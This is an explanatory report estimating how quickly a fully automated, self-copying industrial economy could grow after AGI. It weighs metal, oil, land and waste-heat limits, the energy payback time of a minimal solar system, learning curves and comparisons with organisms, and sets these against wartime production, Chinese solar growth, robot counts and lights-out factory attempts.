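At today's ore grades, replacing copper with aluminium takes extra energy. Smelting a tonne of aluminium takes about 15 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity, so smelting the half tonne that replaces a tonne of copper takes about 7.5 MWh. Grinding hard rock takes roughly 20 kilowatt-hours a tonne, or 4 MWh for each tonne of copper at today's grade and 8 MWh if the ore is half as rich. On this rough comparison, which leaves out refining for both metals, aluminium starts to save energy when copper ore falls to about 0.25 per cent. Binder estimates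 that ore will reach this grade when the economy is five times its present size. Copper scarcity should therefore stop raising costs much beyond that point, except where the smaller size of copper parts matters.

Other substitutes reduce performance more. Strong permanent magnets for hot motors contain dysprosium, which is such a small part of its ore that miners would have to extract 50 to 100 times as much of other rare earth metals to get it. Iron oxide magnets don't need dysprosium but store about a tenth as much magnetic energy. Cobalt is easier to replace because a common type of lithium battery already works without it. USGS's *Cobalt* (2026) gives reserves of 12 million tonnes, about 39 years of output.

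Some machines that make hydrogen from water need about 400 kilograms of iridium for each gigawatt of capacity, though an older type needs none. The world produces 7 to 8 tonnes of iridium a year, enough for about 19 gigawatts.

Recycling sorted scrap takes much less energy than producing new metal. Heating and melting a tonne of pure aluminium takes about 0.3 MWh in theory, a fiftieth of the electricity needed to smelt it, and a tonne of copper takes about 0.2 MWh. Real furnaces use more, and collecting and separating the scrap takes extra work. In the United States, worn-out products supplied only about 7 per cent of the copper used in 2025, while scrap of all kinds supplied about 60 per cent of the nickel.

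Recovery is high when one owner keeps track of the material. Oil companies rent a heavy brine containing caesium to drill wells, and USGS's *Cesium* (2026) reports that they return nearly 85 per cent of it for reuse. The machines in a self-copying base would all have one owner, with records of what they contained, so the recovery rate might be at least as high. This would help mostly after growth had slowed.

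Seawater is a realistic source of iodine. A plant that recovered all the iodine would have to process about 17 million tonnes of water for each tonne it produced. Lifting that water 10 metres takes about 450 MWh, so lifting enough to supply the 18 TW solar system would use less than two days of the system's output. If the process used as much energy as desalination, it would use about six months of output. Seaweed could concentrate some of the iodine, since kelp can build up to 0.45 per cent iodine in its dry mass, and Schnebele notes that seaweed was a major source until 1959. At that concentration, supplying all the iodine from kelp would take about 360 million tonnes of dried kelp.

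Copper is more than a hundred times scarcer than iodine in seawater, so pumping the water alone would take far more energy than grinding ordinary rock. But getting a tonne of copper from rock at average crustal concentration would still require crushing almost 16,000 tonnes of rock, which takes about 320 MWh before any chemical processing. Replacing the copper in today's economy this way would mean digging a pit a kilometre deep and nearly 70 kilometres on each side.

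### Running out of oil

Fossil fuels are a tighter limit than metals because burning them uses them up. The world has extracted 1,572 billion barrels of oil, and about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. Binder estimates that about 500 billion of the extracted barrels went into making today's buildings and machines, and people burned the rest in cars, heating and other everyday uses.

He writes in one place that a fourfold economy would largely exhaust the oil, and in another that oil can't build much more than twice the present capital stock. The difference seems to come from what each figure counts. A fourfold economy needs three more sets of today's capital. At 500 billion barrels each, these would take all the remaining oil, leaving none for trucks or heating while people build them. With those uses included, each new set takes 700 billion to a trillion barrels, so oil runs out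 when the economy is around three times its present size. Rising costs would slow growth before then.

Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times larger, and coal would last longer still. Warming would become a problem sooner. The oil, gas and coal that Binder counts as used to build today's capital stock produced roughly 500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. At the usual estimate of 0.45°C of warming per trillion tonnes, building each new economy of today's size in the same way would warm the planet by almost a quarter of a degree. Growing the economy eightfold would add about 1.6°C, not counting the fuel burned to run it. Capturing the carbon dioxide would reduce the warming but require more machinery and energy.

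Binder therefore recalculates growth with electricity replacing fossil fuels. He assumes that one unit of electricity can replace three of fuel, which raises demand for electricity by 42 per cent. The table uses projected costs for 2030, except for the two fossil-fuel cases.

| Energy source | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at today's costs | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
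| Solar without storage | 0.68 | 1.0 years |
| Wind | 0.65 | 1.1 years |
| Fossil fuels, oil and gas needing 5× the capital | 0.58 | 1.2 years |
| Nuclear | 0.50 | 1.4 years |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.45 | 1.5 years |

Solar with batteries is the most useful comparison because factories need to run at night to reach these growth rates. Four hours of storage would not power them through a whole night, so the true figure could be lower. The calculation also leaves out new transmission lines.

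A country that cared only about growth would keep burning oil for some time, since fossil fuels still give faster growth than solar with batteries even when oil and gas need five times as much capital. At ten times as much, growth on fossil fuels falls to 0.41 and solar gives faster growth. Depletion alone might therefore cause the switch too late to protect the climate.

### Land and heat

If metals and energy are available, the next limits are space and temperature. Covering all the world's land with Binder's solar design would supply about 6,000 TW. Supplying the present 18 TW would take 0.3 per cent of the land, an area about the size of Sweden. Five doublings of that supply would cover a tenth of all land, and 8.4 doublings would cover all of it, including farms, cities and Antarctica. The Earth's surface absorbs around 80,000 TW of sunlight, most of it at sea, and floating panels could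 use some of that.

Heat could stop growth sooner. Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat, which the planet then has to radiate into space. To do so, it must get warmer. If a power system releases P watts of heat that would not otherwise have reached the Earth's surface, the eventual warming in degrees Celsius is about

0.8 × P / (5.1 × 10¹⁴)

where the large number is the Earth's surface area in square metres. The factor of 0.8 matches a warming of 3°C for a doubling of carbon dioxide, and it could be a third higher or lower.

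The heat from 18 TW warms the planet by only about 0.03°C. Warming it by a full degree takes about 630 TW, which is 35 times as much, or five doublings. Nuclear plants would reach a degree at about 210 TW of electricity, three and a half doublings from 18 TW, because they release about two units of waste heat for every unit of electricity.

Solar panels also add heat, because they absorb sunlight that the ground would have reflected. Bright desert reflects about a third of the sunlight that hits it, while a panel reflects a tenth or less. Panels in a desert absorb about as much extra light as they deliver in electricity, so solar power there would also add a degree at somewhere near 600 TW. Panels over dark ground or water add much less heat. Builders could gain a few doublings by choosing darker sites, but they would have to clear forests or build at sea.

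At a growth rate of 0.45 a year, power output would rise from 18 TW to 630 TW in about eight years. People could offset the warming by reflecting sunlight elsewhere, for example with bright surfaces or particles in the upper atmosphere. They could also move heavy industry into space, if the lunar designs work. Without either, one more doubling of power output would bring the warming to 2°C, and another would bring it to 4°C.

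### Would scarcity stop growth or only raise prices?

In the pessimistic case, growth is too fast for mineral exploration to keep up. Copper reserves more than tripled after 1970, but explorers had over fifty years to find the new deposits. If the economy doubled every year, they would have perhaps five. Current reserves would barely cover one doubling of the copper in use, and a shortage of one part can hold up a whole factory. Paying more also does not always produce more permits or more of the rare by-products of mining.

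A mineral shortage usually means higher prices. When copper becomes expensive, miners dig poorer ore and engineers switch to aluminium. Both take extra machinery, which slows growth but doesn't stop it. We can estimate the slowdown from Binder's results for copper, nickel, lead and zinc, where the time the economy needs to reproduce its capital rises linearly with the capital those mines require. If that relationship held up to 100 times today's capital, growth would still be about 0.63 a year. At 1,000 times, it would be about 0.22, with a doubling time of just over three years.

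Those multiples match Binder's range for the extra energy needed to extract copper from ordinary rock. The real slowdown would be larger, because the line includes the mining machinery but not the extra power plants. Replacing copper with aluminium would also make most of this extraction unnecessary. For common metals, then, the reply to the pessimistic case is the stronger argument, provided that mining capacity has time to catch up. Shortages of a few rare elements could still delay particular designs, and those delays would matter most in the first years after factories can fully copy themselves.

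Higher copper prices lead people to find more copper, but the Earth can radiate more heat only by warming up. Growth on Earth could therefore end after five or six doublings of today's power use, with plenty of iron and aluminium left to mine. The material-limit version of the fifty-year claim would then be false on Earth, even though the machines had multiplied as quickly as its supporters expect.

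## How fast copying could become with better technology

Binder expects a fully automated economy to double about once a year with the methods factories already use. Over several decades, AGI would presumably find better methods. Nobody can list them in advance, but the physical limits on how little energy it takes to make a machine give an idea of how fast copying could become.

### Energy payback time

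The energy payback time of a power source is how long it takes to produce the energy that went into building it. Suppose a solar panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to build from raw materials and produces 10 MJ a day. Its payback time is ten days. If all the energy goes into making more panels, a field of 1,000 panels collects enough on the first day to build 100 new ones. Those panels then collect energy too, so the field doubles in 6.9 days. In general, if E is the payback time, the growth rate g can be at most

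g = 1/E

and the doubling time is at least 0.693 × E.

The same limit applies to any economy that gets all its power from these panels. If its factories multiplied faster than its panels, each factory would get less and less power, until some stood idle. The real growth rate would be lower than the limit, because the formula assumes that making panels takes only energy and that all the energy goes to making them.

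Silicon solar panels take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, so an economy that ran on them could not double in less than about eight months. One reader of Forethought's note on the industrial explosion objected that it had ignored this limit. Another replied that no law of physics requires a year, since duckweed, a small floating plant, can double in a day or two on sunlight. In 2026 Binder tried to settle the question by designing a minimal solar power system to copy itself as quickly as possible.

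### The slowest sector in a solar economy

Binder first extends the idea of payback to every industry in his production tables. A steel industry's payback time, for instance, is how long it takes to make all the steel needed for another steel industry of the same size, including the steel in its suppliers' new machines. In an economy that runs on today's solar panels, the payback time is 19 days for iron and steel and 29 days for machine tools. For electric power it is about 1.6 years, far longer than for any other sector he lists. The whole economy can grow at a rate of at most 0.48 a year, doubling every 1.4 years at best.

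An economy can grow more slowly than any of its industries could alone. In the two-industry economy of smelters and machine shops, without wear, each industry has a payback time of one year, which would allow growth of 100 per cent a year. But both need new machines from the same shops, so the economy grows at only 50 per cent a year.

For this reason, better power sources speed up the whole economy less than their payback times suggest. Binder finds that an economy with today's mix of energy sources could grow at a rate of 1.15 a year once it no longer needs buildings and services for human workers. If energy were free, the rate would rise only to about 1.5, a doubling time of five and a half months, because steel and machine tools would then limit growth.

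### The least energy that materials need

Turning ore into metal takes a minimum amount of energy, whatever process is used. Iron ore, for example, is iron bound to oxygen, and separating them takes energy. Chemists can calculate the minimum for each material from a quantity called the Gibbs free energy. The table gives Binder's figures in MJ per kilogram.

| Material | Energy used today | Thermodynamic minimum |
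|---|---|---|
| Steel | 13 | 6.6 |
| Polyethylene | 28 | 17.5 |
| Aluminium | 76 | 29 |
| Silicon in electronic switches | 66 | 8 |
| Copper | 37 | Below zero |

The minimum energy needed to extract copper from its ore is below zero because the sulphur in the ore releases energy as it reacts with oxygen. Mines still use a lot of energy to crush the ore.

The best iron and aluminium plants already use no more than about twice the minimum energy, and decades of engineering have barely changed that. Getting closer usually takes extra equipment to recover heat, which also takes energy to build. Silicon production has more room for improvement, but that doesn't mean an improvement is easy to find. Titanium makers, for example, still use an old, energy-intensive process because every attempt to replace it has failed. Using less material is the easier way to shorten the payback time.

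### A solar power system that lasts one year

Most of the material in an ordinary panel protects it outdoors for decades, but Binder's panel needs to last only one year. It is a plastic film that robots would unroll on the ground and fasten with steel staples. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre, compared with more than 10 kilograms for an ordinary panel. Its two light-absorbing layers are each half a micrometre thick, enough to capture about 99 per cent of the light they can use.

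That square metre of film takes about 4.1 MJ to make. In a sunny place it delivers an average of 40 watts over day and night, so it generates the energy used to make it in a little over a day. Recovering the energy used to make the rest of the system takes longer. Cables and converters collect the power and raise its voltage, and aluminium lines on steel towers carry it to the factories. Iron-air batteries, which store energy by turning iron ore into iron and release it by letting the iron rust, supply power at night.

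| Distance to the factories | Payback without storage | Payback with storage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 1.7 days | 4.3 days |
| 100 km | 2.7 days | 4.8 days |
| 500 km | 6.7 days | 7.2 days |
| 1,000 km | 12.3 days | 10.4 days |
| 3,000 km | 43.1 days | 28.4 days |

Batteries shorten the payback time over long distances by evening out the flow of power. Without them, a line has to carry the full midday peak and sits idle at night, so it needs about 2.5 times as much aluminium for the same average power.

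With storage and 1,000 km between the panels and the factories, the payback time is 10.4 days, of which the panels account for 1.8, the batteries for 2.0, and the cables, converters and power lines for 6.6. Making every material with the minimum energy that thermodynamics allows would shorten the payback time to 3.4 days. Moving the factories next to the panels would shorten it to 4.3 days without any improvement in chemistry.

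Nobody has built this system, and parts of it have not been shown to last a year. Manufacturers do not yet make the two-layer perovskite panels on a large scale. The battery's catalyst has worked for hundreds of hours in tests, but a year is 8,760 hours. With a simpler catalyst, the battery would return about 50 per cent of the stored energy instead of 55, so that problem looks manageable. A film that failed after three months would be a worse problem, although three months is still many times the film's payback time.

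The thin design would be useful even if other industries limited the economy to doubling once a year, because replacing the whole system every year would take only about 3 per cent of the electricity it produces.

### Factories and waiting time

The 10.4 days cover the energy needed to make the system's parts, but not the energy needed to build the factories that make them. An aluminium smelting cell takes about 2.6 million MJ to build. It makes 810 tonnes of aluminium a year, which take about 62 million MJ to produce. The cell therefore has to run for about 16 days before the energy used to produce its aluminium equals the energy used to build the cell.

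If growth were slow, the energy used to build a cell would hardly matter, because it would be spread over a year's worth of aluminium. But when an economy grows at a rate g, the average age of its equipment is only 1/g. If the system doubles every 13 days, the average cell is about 19 days old, and building the cells adds more than 80 per cent to the energy used to make the aluminium produced so far.

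Binder makes the same estimate for 36 processes and adds them up. If E is the payback time without factories, the growth rate satisfies

Eg + Kg² = 1

The second term is the energy used to build the factories, which matters more as growth speeds up. K is the sum of each process's share of the payback time multiplied by the time its equipment takes to break even. With E at 10.4 days and K at 154 square days, the shortest possible doubling time is 13 days. If building the factories took no energy, it would be about seven days.

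Waiting adds a little more to the doubling time, just as construction delays slow the wider economy. Most of the system's parts are delayed only a day or two, partly because a field that robots finish at sunset produces nothing until morning. Binder allows two to three weeks to build most factories and up to five weeks for the hottest ones, whose linings crack if they heat up too quickly. These delays bring the shortest doubling time to about 16 days.

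The AI model Claude estimated the equipment and building times, and some of its estimates look optimistic. For example, trucks break even in 38 days in the design, compared with 732 days in today's economy. But the result doesn't depend much on these estimates. Binder finds that the system could still double in 32 days with as much equipment as today's industries use. If every plant took 168 days to build, as Tesla's Shanghai factory did, the same equations would also give a doubling time of about 32 days. If every plant took a full year, the doubling time would still be only about seven weeks, as long as builders spread the energy use evenly over construction.

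The second reader was right that energy doesn't rule out doubling within weeks, but this limit covers only the power system and the industries that supply it. Binder thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to slow growth much. He is less sure about robots, vehicles and silicon chips, which have long supply chains and need far more precise manufacturing. Nobody has made a comparable estimate of how quickly a chip plant could produce the parts for another chip plant.

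### Getting faster with experience

In the Forethought note, Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up as factories gain experience. In many industries, costs fall by a roughly constant percentage each time total production doubles. If robots became half as expensive to make, the same factories could make twice as many, and the growth rate would double.

Good data on robots was lacking, so this estimate of how quickly their growth could speed up uses data from other industries. Costs halve after production doubles 1 to 2.5 times in hardware industries and 2 to 10 times in energy industries. For the whole economy the figure is about three doublings, though it comes from a study that counted research spending instead of units produced. The resulting estimate is that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

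Suppose the first doubling takes a year, and better technology halves the doubling time after every three doublings. The first three doublings then take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the next three take nine months. Thirty doublings, which multiply the number of robots a billionfold, take just under six years, compared with thirty years if the doubling time stayed at one year.

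Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots on Earth could grow about a billionfold. When they wrote, people had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots. If robots could use 5 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and each needed as much power as a human body, there could be 100 trillion of them. The experience of building that many would shorten the doubling time to a few days on their cautious estimate and a few hours on their middle one. Their most aggressive estimate is less than a second, which is absurd for a factory, so the trend must break down at some point.

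The calculation's main weakness is that robots start from a very small number and other industries don't. The number of robots can double thirty times, but world power use can double only five or six times before waste heat becomes a serious problem. Steelmakers and miners have also had centuries to learn, so their next few doublings may bring smaller savings. If power stations and mines need three doublings to halve their costs, their first six doublings take four and a half years instead of six, and the sixth still takes six months. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that one kind of equipment that improves slowly could hold back the rest, and that growth has less time to speed up if it starts close to the Earth's limits.

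Past cost savings may also overstate how much faster a robot economy could become. Some came from using less human labour or moving to places with lower wages, which would not help factories that already run without people. But one commenter suggested that a superintelligent AI would learn more than people do from each doubling. That seems likely for product design and factory layout, but is less likely for anything that takes a long test, such as measuring how quickly a bearing wears.

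### How fast living things copy themselves

To estimate the maximum speed, Davidson and Hadshar look at organisms, which already copy themselves. The figures below are for good conditions.

| Organism | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Fastest cyanobacteria and microalgae | A couple of hours |
| Duckweed | One or two days |
| Fruit flies | A little over a day |
| Rats | About six weeks |

Davidson and Hadshar calculate the fruit fly figure from a single pair. At 29°C, a fly egg becomes an adult in seven days, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day, so two flies could become 202 adults in eight days if every egg survived. The researchers give more weight to flies and rats than to bacteria because complicated work probably needs something like a brain. They take days or weeks as the shortest time in which the number of robots could ever double.

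Small organisms have more surface relative to their mass, an advantage that large machines can't easily copy. A cell takes in food through its surface. If it were ten times as long in every direction, it would have 100 times the surface but 1,000 times the mass, so taking in its own weight would take ten times as long. Larger animals partly make up for this with guts and lungs, and factories do so with pipes and conveyor belts. Even so, rats, which are roughly 70 times the length of fruit flies, take about 35 times as long to double in number.

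Organisms also get a lot of help from their surroundings. Flies and rats eat food that other organisms have made, so their closure is low. Algae are a better comparison because they build themselves from carbon dioxide, water, sunlight and dissolved minerals. The geneticist George Church (2018) says in *Church Speaks* that under ideal conditions cyanobacteria may be seven to ten times as productive per photon as land plants. But even algae need their nutrients already dissolved, so they don't have to crush rock or heat a furnace.

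Algae also make a much narrower range of things than an economy does. Binder points out that they can't generate electricity, form large stable structures or send energy over long distances. In his solar design at 1,000 km, cables, converters and power lines take more than half the energy. A cell needs none of these because it uses energy where it collects it.

One commenter proposed using biology to make the robots. A population of 1,000 one-milligram fruit flies that doubled every two days could weigh as much as 10 billion 100-kilogram robots after 100 days. The flies would then merge and change form, as a caterpillar does when it becomes a butterfly. But in the last two days alone, they would need enough food to produce another 500 million tonnes of flies. Another commenter replied that designing such creatures would take a superintelligent understanding of biology. Forethought also notes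 that nobody can program a fruit fly the way they can program a computer.

A third commenter asked why evolution should have found the fastest possible way to copy anything, and argued that if biology can double in days, a superintelligence should be able to do better. That is a fair objection to treating fruit flies as a speed limit. But while flies show that complex things can copy themselves within days, they are weak evidence of how fast an industrial base could, because it would also have to make steel and chips.

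### What nanotechnology would add

Molecular nanotechnology would use molecule-sized machines to build products by placing atoms or molecules in exact positions. It would combine the speed of small organisms with the range of products that factories make. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* places it last of three phases, after AI-directed human workers and self-copying machines.

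*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that self-copying molecular machines already exist in nature. Algae are solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, and they contain ribosomes, which assemble proteins by following genetic instructions. This is good evidence that molecular machines can follow instructions and copy themselves, but weaker evidence that they could make everything an economy needs, since proteins can't replace copper wire or a furnace lining.

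Other proposals use materials stiffer and tougher than protein. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* examines a scenario from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which an AI makes tiny diamond-like machines that copy themselves using solar power. Scientists have moved single atoms with the tip of a microscope since 1989, but nobody has built a non-biological molecular machine that can make another. One commenter on the Forethought note suspected that a superintelligence could build such a machine in a few days with one laboratory, but gave no evidence for that timescale.

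Binder leaves nanotechnology out of his solar design but considers what it could change. Tiny machines that store energy overnight and send it across a continent would need batteries and power lines, so they would still take weeks to double. If the machines did all their work where they collected the sunlight, the thickness of the panels would limit their growth, and Binder can't rule out a doubling time of several days.

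### How much of the fifty years this saves

Better technology mostly shortens the last of the three periods after AGI, when a closed production loop grows towards the material limit. In the earlier example with 35 years of preparation, that growth takes fifteen doublings.

| How the base grows | Time for fifteen doublings |
|---|---|
| Doubles every five years | 75 years |
| First doubling takes five years, then growth speeds up | 29 years |
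| Doubles every year | 15 years |
| First doubling takes one year, then growth speeds up | 5.8 years |
| Doubles every 16 days | 8 months |

In the rows where growth speeds up with experience, the growth rate doubles after every three doublings of the base. If the base can double every year from the start, experience saves less than fifteen years, even in the fastest row. If the first doubling takes five years, the base can reach the material limit within fifty years as long as growth speeds up with experience and the loop closes within 21 years. Without that speedup, fifty years is too short even if the loop closes on the first day of AGI.

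None of these calculations estimates how long it will take to build the first self-copying factories. Binder's growth estimates start only once capable robots exist. Experience with such factories can't begin until some exist, and a solar power system that doubles in 16 days still needs robots that can install and repair it. Nanotechnology might make those robots unnecessary, but then the wait would depend on how long nanotechnology takes to invent.

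## How fast real industries have expanded and automated

Binder calculated a yearly doubling for an economy that doesn't exist yet. Some real industries have grown at least that fast, though always with human workers and materials from a larger economy. Other firms have spent decades trying to run factories without people, but nobody has yet combined growth that fast with factories that run without people.

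### Industrial robots

Most robots in factories are programmable arms that weld, paint or move parts. According to Forethought, the most recent doubling in the number of robots took six years. The newest figures show slightly slower growth. The International Federation of Robotics, in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, puts the world stock at 5 million in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier. The stock grew by 9 per cent that year, and at that rate it would double in eight years.

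Factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, but the number in use rose by only about 410,000, so roughly a third of the new robots replaced old ones. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) expects annual installations to rise from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029. At that pace, annual installations would take ten years to double.

These figures depend on manufacturers' demand for robots as well as on how many the industry could build. In 2025 installations rose by 20 per cent in China but fell by 19 per cent in Japan. The robots also do a narrow range of work. According to Yeni Şafak's *Global industrial robot stock crosses 5 million mark*, 59 per cent of new ones move parts or load machines, and 16 per cent weld or solder. According to I-Connect007, even South Korea, one of the most automated countries, has only 1,220 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, or about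 one for every eight workers. Demand would be very different if robots could do any factory job, so the seven-year doubling is weak evidence about how fast a self-copying base could grow.

### Humanoid robots

Humanoid robots are meant to work in places designed for people, and their numbers have grown much faster from a much smaller start. Counts for 2025 differ. IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* gives about 7,000 but leaves out models shorter than 140 centimetres. TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026) gives about 13,000.

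Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports that more than 22,000 humanoid robots were shipped in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) gives 19,100, up from 5,100. Both counts imply that shipments doubled about every six months. A Chinese industry alliance claims that Chinese firms alone shipped more than 30,000, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). Counterpoint Research expected more than 50,000 for all of 2026, about three times its figure for 2025, which would mean a doubling time of a little over seven months.

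Announcements by the largest maker, AGIBOT of Shanghai, make its growth look faster than it is. AGIBOT (2025) announced its 5,000th robot on 8 December 2025, and AGIBOT (2026) announced its 10,000th on 30 March 2026, so its cumulative output doubled in less than four months. The next 5,000 took about three months, so monthly output rose by only about a quarter. Counterpoint Research puts the company's shipments at 9,700 in the first half of 2026. For the third quarter, IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) gives AGIBOT 28.8 per cent of just over 16,000 shipments worldwide, or about 4,600 robots, slightly below its quarterly average for the first half. Yet in July the company expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots during the year, according to the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026).

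Few of these humanoid robots do factory work. By Counterpoint Research's count, more than 60 per cent of shipments in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research or the collection of training data. Another 13 per cent went to manufacturing and 5 per cent to warehouses, about 4,000 robots in total. According to WAM's source, more than 70 per cent had industrial or commercial uses, but "commercial" may include robots that greet or entertain customers. In Reuters' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*, IFR's secretary general says that carmakers are testing humanoids in single or double digits per plant.

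### Solar panels, aircraft and ships

Chinese solar manufacturing grew almost as fast as the calculated growth of a robot economy, and did so for longer than most booms last. Chinese factories made about 11 gigawatts of panels in 2010, 125 in 2020 and 500 in 2023. Output doubled every 2.4 years over the whole period and every 1.5 years after 2020. By 2023, the factories could make far more panels than anyone would buy. Prices fell below the cost of production, and output rose by less than a fifth in 2024 because demand was weak.

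American war production grew even faster. The United States built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944, doubling output every year. The later aircraft were also heavier on average, so the count understates the growth. Merchant shipyards built ships with about 1.1 million tons of cargo capacity in 1941 and 19 million in 1943, doubling output roughly every six months. The first Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel, took about eight months to build, but by 1943 the average was around six weeks. One yard assembled a Liberty ship in under five days from large prefabricated sections.

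Machine tools are especially relevant to self-copying because they cut the parts for other machines, including more machine tools. American output rose from about $200 million in 1939 to $1.3 billion in 1942, doubling every 13 months. Orders then fell because the war factories had most of the tools they needed.

All of these industries drew on a larger economy. Carmakers switched from civilian cars to aircraft and tanks, while the aircraft industry's workforce grew from well under 100,000 to about two million. Every war industry needed steel, but American steel output rose by only a third between 1940 and 1944. Solar manufacturers bought their aluminium and glass from industries that were already huge, and purified much of their silicon with electricity from coal.

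| Industry or economy | Period | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US merchant shipbuilding | 1941–1943 | 17-fold | 6 months |
| Humanoid robot shipments, with forecast | 2025–2026 | 3-fold | 7 months |
| US military aircraft | 1940–1944 | 16-fold | 1 year |
| US machine tools | 1939–1942 | 6.5-fold | 1.1 years |
| Chinese solar panels | 2010–2023 | 45-fold | 2.4 years |
| Chinese steel | 2000–2010 | 5-fold | 4.3 years |
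| US economy | 1940–1944 | 1.8-fold | 5 years |
| Chinese electricity | 2000–2010 | 3-fold | 6 years |
| Stock of industrial robots | 2018–2025 | 2-fold | Just under 7 years |
| US steel | 1940–1944 | 1.3-fold | 9.5 years |

The top half of the table lists single industries, which could take steel, power and workers from elsewhere. A self-copying industrial base would have to double its steel and electricity as often as it doubles its robots, and no large country has ever come close to doubling either in a year. China after 2000 is probably the closest example of a whole industrial base growing quickly, and even there electricity took six years to double.

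Binder's rate is therefore about six times faster than the best large-scale precedent. One reason is that China invested only around 40 per cent of its output in those years, much of it in housing, roads and railways, while Binder's highest rates assume that all output goes into additional productive capital. Chinese workers also had to move from farms and learn new trades. These differences could explain much of the gap, but nobody has tested whether they explain all of it.

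### How long factories take to build

Tesla's factory in Shanghai is the usual example of fast construction. Tesla broke ground in January 2019 and delivered the first cars at the end of that December. Construction took 168 working days, or about eight calendar months. The local government quickly supplied land, permits and a power connection. Tesla was also copying its existing car and production process, so its suppliers knew what to make.

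An ordinary factory takes one to two years to build, according to Forethought. That time includes getting permits, laying foundations, waiting for equipment and getting it to work. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in Michigan in April 1941, and the first complete bomber came out about a year and a half later. The company did not get close to its goal of one bomber an hour until 1944. It had to make thousands of special tools, train workers who had never built an aircraft, and keep up with design changes.

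Advanced chip plants take even longer. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, started building its first Arizona plant in April 2021 and began mass production there in late 2024, about three and a half years later. In 2023 it blamed delays on a shortage of people who knew how to install the equipment. Similar plants in Taiwan, where experienced crews move from one site to the next, take roughly two years. The plants need very clean rooms and floors that hardly vibrate, and some machines take more than a year to arrive. Tuning the process is also slow, because a wafer can take three months to go through more than a thousand steps.

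AGI could remove some of these delays. An AI system that knows how to install a chipmaking machine can be copied to every site, so there would be no shortage of expertise once robots could do the physical work. It could also plan the whole project before construction began. But a wafer would still take three months to process unless the machines got faster. AI could run many trials at once, but it would have to wait for the first results to learn from them.

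Later copies of a factory or production line usually go up faster than the first. AGIBOT's first factory workstation took about four months to start work, and the Shanghai government reports that later ones took one to two weeks. Tesla needed 46 days to clear an old car line at its plant in Fremont, California, according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*, and it was making humanoid robots there about five months after the last cars came off. The building, power supply and workforce were already in place. A base that had built one complete copy of itself could save time in the same way on later copies, but not on the first. If the first copy needed a new mine, getting from discovery to production would take thirteen years or more at today's pace, longer than any of the construction times above.

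### Attempts to run factories without people

A "lights-out" factory can run in the dark because nobody works on the production floor. Robots at a Fanuc factory have assembled other robots since the early 2000s, sometimes for as long as 30 days without supervision. In 2012, a Philips electric shaver plant in the Netherlands had 128 robot arms and a few dozen workers per shift, about a tenth as many workers as its sister plant in China. Both factories make large numbers of similar products from small, mostly rigid parts. People still design the production lines, repair them and supply the materials.

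Tesla tried to automate further, with a product that was harder to assemble. It planned to make 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of 2017, on lines with far more robots and conveyors than usual, but did not reach that rate until the end of June 2018. Workers had to remove a complicated network of conveyors that moved parts around the factory. Tesla also added an assembly line in a large tent, where people did most of the work. Elon Musk, its chief executive, wrote that "humans are underrated" and admitted that excessive automation had been his mistake.

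One of Tesla's failed robots was supposed to lay fibreglass mats on battery packs, but its gripper kept failing to pick up the soft, fluffy material. Tesla's engineers eventually asked what the mats were for, found that they made no noticeable difference to noise in the car, and removed them. The gripper was inadequate, but a better designer would have left the mats out from the start. AGI could therefore make up for some poor hardware by redesigning products so that robots can build them, with fewer cables and soft parts and easy-to-reach connectors.

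Machine shops have had more modest success. One engineer said a former employer had been trying to automate its production fully for more than a decade. Robots loaded parts into machine tools, cleaned the parts and put them into measuring machines. These robotic cells often ran unattended for six hours or more, though some needed frequent attention, for example to replace worn cutting tips or clear tangled metal shavings. Six hours covers most of a night shift, but a self-copying base has to keep running for years.

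The table lists jobs that people have typically kept in automated factories, with the most likely reason in each case.

| Job | What robots mainly lack |
|---|---|
| Finding out why parts are the wrong size | Intelligence |
| Adapting a production line to a new product | Intelligence |
| Clearing tangled metal shavings | Intelligence, since simple tongs can grip them |
| Changing small cutting tips | Intelligence and fine control |
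| Fitting cables, hoses and soft mats | Fine control and a sense of touch |
| Repairing machines in cramped spaces | Intelligence and suitable hands |
| Working for years without breaking down | Durable hardware |

Most of these jobs need intelligence, including several that look like dexterity problems. If AGI arrived tomorrow, the same cells would probably run much longer without human help. The jobs in the last two rows matter most for a base that must maintain itself.

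### Intelligence or hardware?

Remote control can help distinguish hardware limits from software limits. If a person can do a job through a robot's cameras and arms, the hardware is good enough and the software is the limit. IFR says that most humanoids still have specialised uses and often need a person to control them remotely. Better AI could replace the operator in those jobs without any change to the robot. The test is biased, though, because companies choose jobs they already expect the hardware to manage.

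Surgery is a harder test, but surgeons have sewn tissue through remotely controlled instruments since around 2000, usually without any sense of touch. As with the split hook, wear is a larger problem than the lack of touch, and so is cost. A surgical robot costs around $2 million, and hospitals throw away many of its instruments after ten to eighteen operations. A factory would need hands that are cheaper and last for millions of movements.

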